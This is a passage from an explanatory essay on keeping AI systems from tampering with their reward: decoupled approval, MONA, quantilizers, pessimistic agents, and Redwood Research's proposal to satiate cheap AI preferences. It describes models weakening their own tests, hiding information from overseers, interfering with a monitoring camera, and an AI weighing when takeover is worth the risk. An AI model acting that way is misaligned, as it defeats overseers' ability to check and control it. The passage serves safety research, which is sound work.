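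Decoupled approval protects every step from the presser's judgement to the recorded reward, as long as tampering affects all the presser's answers equally. If a robot persuades the presser that leaning on buttons is fine, it changes the answer about that action but not about the other, so the corruption no longer cancels out. A more capable system may find this kind of persuasion easier.

The method also demands more of the presser, who has to judge actions the robot hasn't taken and think about where they would lead. Decoupling the feedback controls only what training reinforces, so it doesn't remove the goal of approval if a network has picked it up in some other way, such as from reading about graders.

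### MONA: approval instead of later reward

Today's language models often work in many steps, and a system can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to keep training from teaching such plans. The system optimizes only one step ahead, but an overseer who thinks further ahead judges each step.

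In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the action at step $t$ gets credit for all the reward that follows. In MONA it gets credit for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary credit}=R_{t+1}+R_{t+2}+\dots+R_m,\qquad \text{MONA credit}=R_{t+1}+A_t.$$

$A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made before anyone sees its results. Knox used the same logic in setting Nexi's discount factor to 0, trusting the trainer to have already considered the future.

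Suppose a model writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets reward if the program passes. For illustration, say the program passes easy tests 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time. Ordinary training then credits the test-writing step with 0.95 for easy tests and 0.60 for thorough ones, which teaches the model to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests and gives the thorough set a reward of 0.8 and the easy set 0.3. The reward for passing later isn't credited to the test-writing step, so the model learns to write thorough tests. This works even if nobody recognizes the easy tests as a trick, as long as the overseer doesn't find them especially impressive.

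Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. Two used language models that worked in two steps. In one, the model could weaken the checks on its own work, as in the example, and in the other it could pass on information in a hidden form. The third was a small gridworld where an agent could interfere with the camera monitoring it. Ordinary training produced the multi-step trick in each setting, and MONA prevented it without extra information about the trick. These were small tests with tricks the researchers had planted, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often real training would need it.

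A system trained this way can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. A Go program trained on a strong player's approval would tend to avoid the surprising moves that have made Go programs better than people. The loss in performance depends on the job. It may be small in office work, where an expert can usually recognize a sensible next step, and large in research.

MONA protects only against plans that spread over several steps. It doesn't prevent flattery, because a flattering answer earns approval within a single step. Developers could also undo the protection by accident if they trained an automatic overseer to predict final scores. The overseer would learn to approve of easy tests because they lead to passes, and its approval would then train the system to seek later reward again.

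As systems improve, developers will want to let them do more between checks. If one step is a whole day of programming, a system can complete a trick that once needed five steps in a single step. Keeping the steps short preserves the protection but requires more oversight, and the overseer still has to understand each step well enough to judge it.

### Choosing at random from the best few

A different kind of limit applies to how hard the system searches. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed one in *Quantilizers*. Start with a base distribution $\gamma$, which says how likely some trusted source, such as a person, would be to choose each action. Rank the actions by expected reward, keep the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and pick from it at random. Ignoring ties at the boundary, the probability of action $a$ is

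$$\pi_q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any kind of harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The designers don't need to know what the harm is. They need only believe that the trusted source rarely causes it.

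Suppose people have supplied 10,000 equally likely plans for the apricot robot. All but one are honest, and their rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100 presses. In the remaining plan, the robot takes the button and earns 1,000 presses.

| Fraction $q$ | Average presses from an honest plan | Chance of choosing the plan that takes the button |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates people) | 50 | 0.01% |
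| 10% | 95 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 1% |
| 0.01% (takes the best plan) | – | 100% |

Lowering $q$ from 100% to 10% nearly doubles the button presses from honest work. Lowering it further to 1% adds very few presses and makes the dangerous plan ten times as likely. A moderate $q$ is the best choice here, though if good honest plans were very rare, the designers would have more reason to lower it.

The risk also grows with repeated choices. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the robot has about a 63% chance of taking the button at least once with $q=10\%$, and is almost certain to take it with $q=1\%$. Even plain imitation carries a risk of about 10% over the same number of decisions. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to controlling a robot's every movement.

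Chatbot developers often do something related already when they subtract a penalty from the reward if a model's outputs become much more or less likely than they were in an earlier version. But the earlier version only predicts what people would write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a prediction is less safe than staying close to what a real person would do. In unfamiliar situations, a careful predictor can't rule out that people would behave oddly, so it has to give odd behaviour some probability. A capable optimizer can then choose that behaviour without a large penalty.

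Quantilization weakens the search for ways to exploit the chain from the button to the reward number, but leaves the chain itself unprotected. Taylor's bound has an advantage over a lock because it doesn't depend on how clever the search is, but it does depend on the base distribution. People who want results beyond human ability will be tempted to replace the human plans in that distribution with those of a more capable AI, and nobody can say how many of those plans would involve seizing the button.

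### Assuming the worst

An agent might avoid the button because it is unsure what would happen. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers several models of the world and judges each policy by the one that predicts the least reward:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\beta}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\text{future reward}\right].$$

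The set $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ contains the most probable models, added in order until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to BoMAI's penalty on memory.) A higher $\beta$ includes less likely models and makes the agent more cautious.

Take the agent whose reward comes either from the number on the magic box or from the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses predict 0.9 for honest work. If the agent neglects its work and holds up a sheet of paper reading 1, the box hypothesis predicts 0.2 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the camera hypothesis. An ordinary planner expects

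$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0.2=0.92$$

from the paper, so it holds it up. A pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ has to include both hypotheses. It values the paper at 0.2 and goes on working. It therefore never runs the experiment that would settle the question, and its uncertainty continues to protect the camera.

With $\beta=0.8$, the set would contain only the camera hypothesis, and the agent would hold up the paper. So the designers have to make the agent pessimistic enough to keep the box hypothesis in the set, without knowing how probable the agent will consider that hypothesis.

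Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing events of a kind that has never happened before, given an assumption about its set of models. The designers don't have to list the events. To learn anything, the agent must defer some decisions to a human mentor. It defers less and less often, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

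Unlike a lock, this protection is meant to hold however capable the agent becomes, and it covers every link that nobody has yet broken. An accidental press could undermine it by setting a precedent. A pessimistic agent may also refuse useful things only because they are new, and the version covered by the proofs, like BoMAI, cannot be run.

### Giving the system what it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) notes that giving an AI a high score takes almost no resources. If an AI mainly wants a high score, developers could give it one as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

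The post compares this with hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure nobody has to. The post also describes a hungry dog that does what its trainer asks if that is the best way to get food, but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when somebody has spilled food nearby. Work that people can't check, such as much alignment research, resembles the case where the trainer can't see the dog.

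Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, described a scenario in which developers punish an AI whenever they catch it cheating for reward, and the AI gets better at avoiding detection until it is confident enough to take over. In Redwood Research's version, the AI already gets nearly all the reward it could want, so it has much less reason to start cheating.

To find the right payment, developers would take a real task and offer the AI a choice:

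- a guaranteed payment $S$, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome, such as an average reward

They adjust $S$ until the AI is indifferent between the two. Leave out the bonus, and let the thing it wants most be worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0, so that $S$ is worth 0.99. If the AI believes with probability $c$ that the developers will pay, cooperating is worth $0.99c$. An attempt to take what it wants, with a probability of success $p$, is worth $p$. It should therefore attempt this only if

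$$p>0.99c.$$

An AI that is 90% sure it will be paid needs about an 89% chance of success. If it thinks the developers are only 50% likely to keep their word, it needs about a 50% chance. Trust is therefore a large part of the remedy, but it may be hard to establish because developers control so much of what an AI believes. The post recommends making promised payments even in experiments.

A payment for each task satisfies an AI only if it cares about each task separately and doesn't also want to protect its future payments. The procedure also can't properly test a wish such as permanent storage, because developers either store the system or don't, and they can't run the experiment twice.

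Finding out what the AI wants may be the hardest part. The post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the two trials the post reproduces, the model chose a donation to charity, but the author had worded the offer so that this option could never be the worse one. In the other, the model said it had no such preferences. An AI without such preferences would give that answer, but so might one that wanted reward and thought developers would disapprove.

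Satisfying a preference may also make the system try less hard. If a preference for reward makes a model try again after its code has failed ten times, a guaranteed reward could make it stop early. People who commented on drafts disagreed sharply. Some saw no reason why the system would become less useful, while others were almost certain it would. Developers can measure any loss of effort on tasks whose results they can check. They could train the system to try harder again, but this might also teach it to be dissatisfied with rewards that are easy to provide.

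Redwood Research hopes for the opposite effect in a mostly well-meaning system. Once reward is secure, the system's wish to be helpful may influence its actions more, and it may cut fewer corners. The post compares this with inoculation prompting, which reduced the wider effects of reward hacking in Anthropic's 2025 study. But a system with a hidden wish for power would also be free to concentrate on that. The post gives the example of an AI whose preferences are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, according to the post, the AI acts almost entirely on ambition, though it still strongly dislikes getting caught.

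One reader called the idea "wildly misguided", arguing that many well-treated subjects in history rebelled anyway. The post had already conceded part of this, noting that people who oppose a regime have more time to organize when they aren't looking for food. The comparison has limits, because human subjects usually want freedom as well as food, while an AI might want only its score. The developers would need to find out whether it does.

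Another reader suggested deliberately giving an AI a preference that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting a tungsten cube on the desk of Anthropic's chief executive. The AI would value each year of having the cube there 21% less than the year before, so half of the total value would come in the first three years. This would keep the incentive separate from training, but the reader doubted that developers could make an AI want the cube as intensely as it will want reward anyway.

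*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the more general objection that an AI with many preferences would never be fully satisfied if even one of them had no limit. A person's need for oxygen, for example, is easy to satisfy, but their wish to improve the world may have no limit, in which case nothing would fully satisfy them.

This is right about whether the AI would ever be content, but it leaves open whether rebelling would be worth the risk. Suppose an AI assigns 90 points to things that people can easily give it and already do, and 10 to something it could get only by taking over. If success would give it all 100 points and failure would leave it with none, it should try only when its chance of success is above 90%. If the split were 99 to 1, the chance would have to be above 99%. Providing these things could therefore restrain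 the AI as long as people have a fair chance of stopping it. An AI that was certain of winning would risk nothing by trying, so even one extra point would be reason enough. Redwood Research accepts that satiation can't control systems much more powerful than humanity, and recommends it mainly for earlier systems whose help people may need with safety research.
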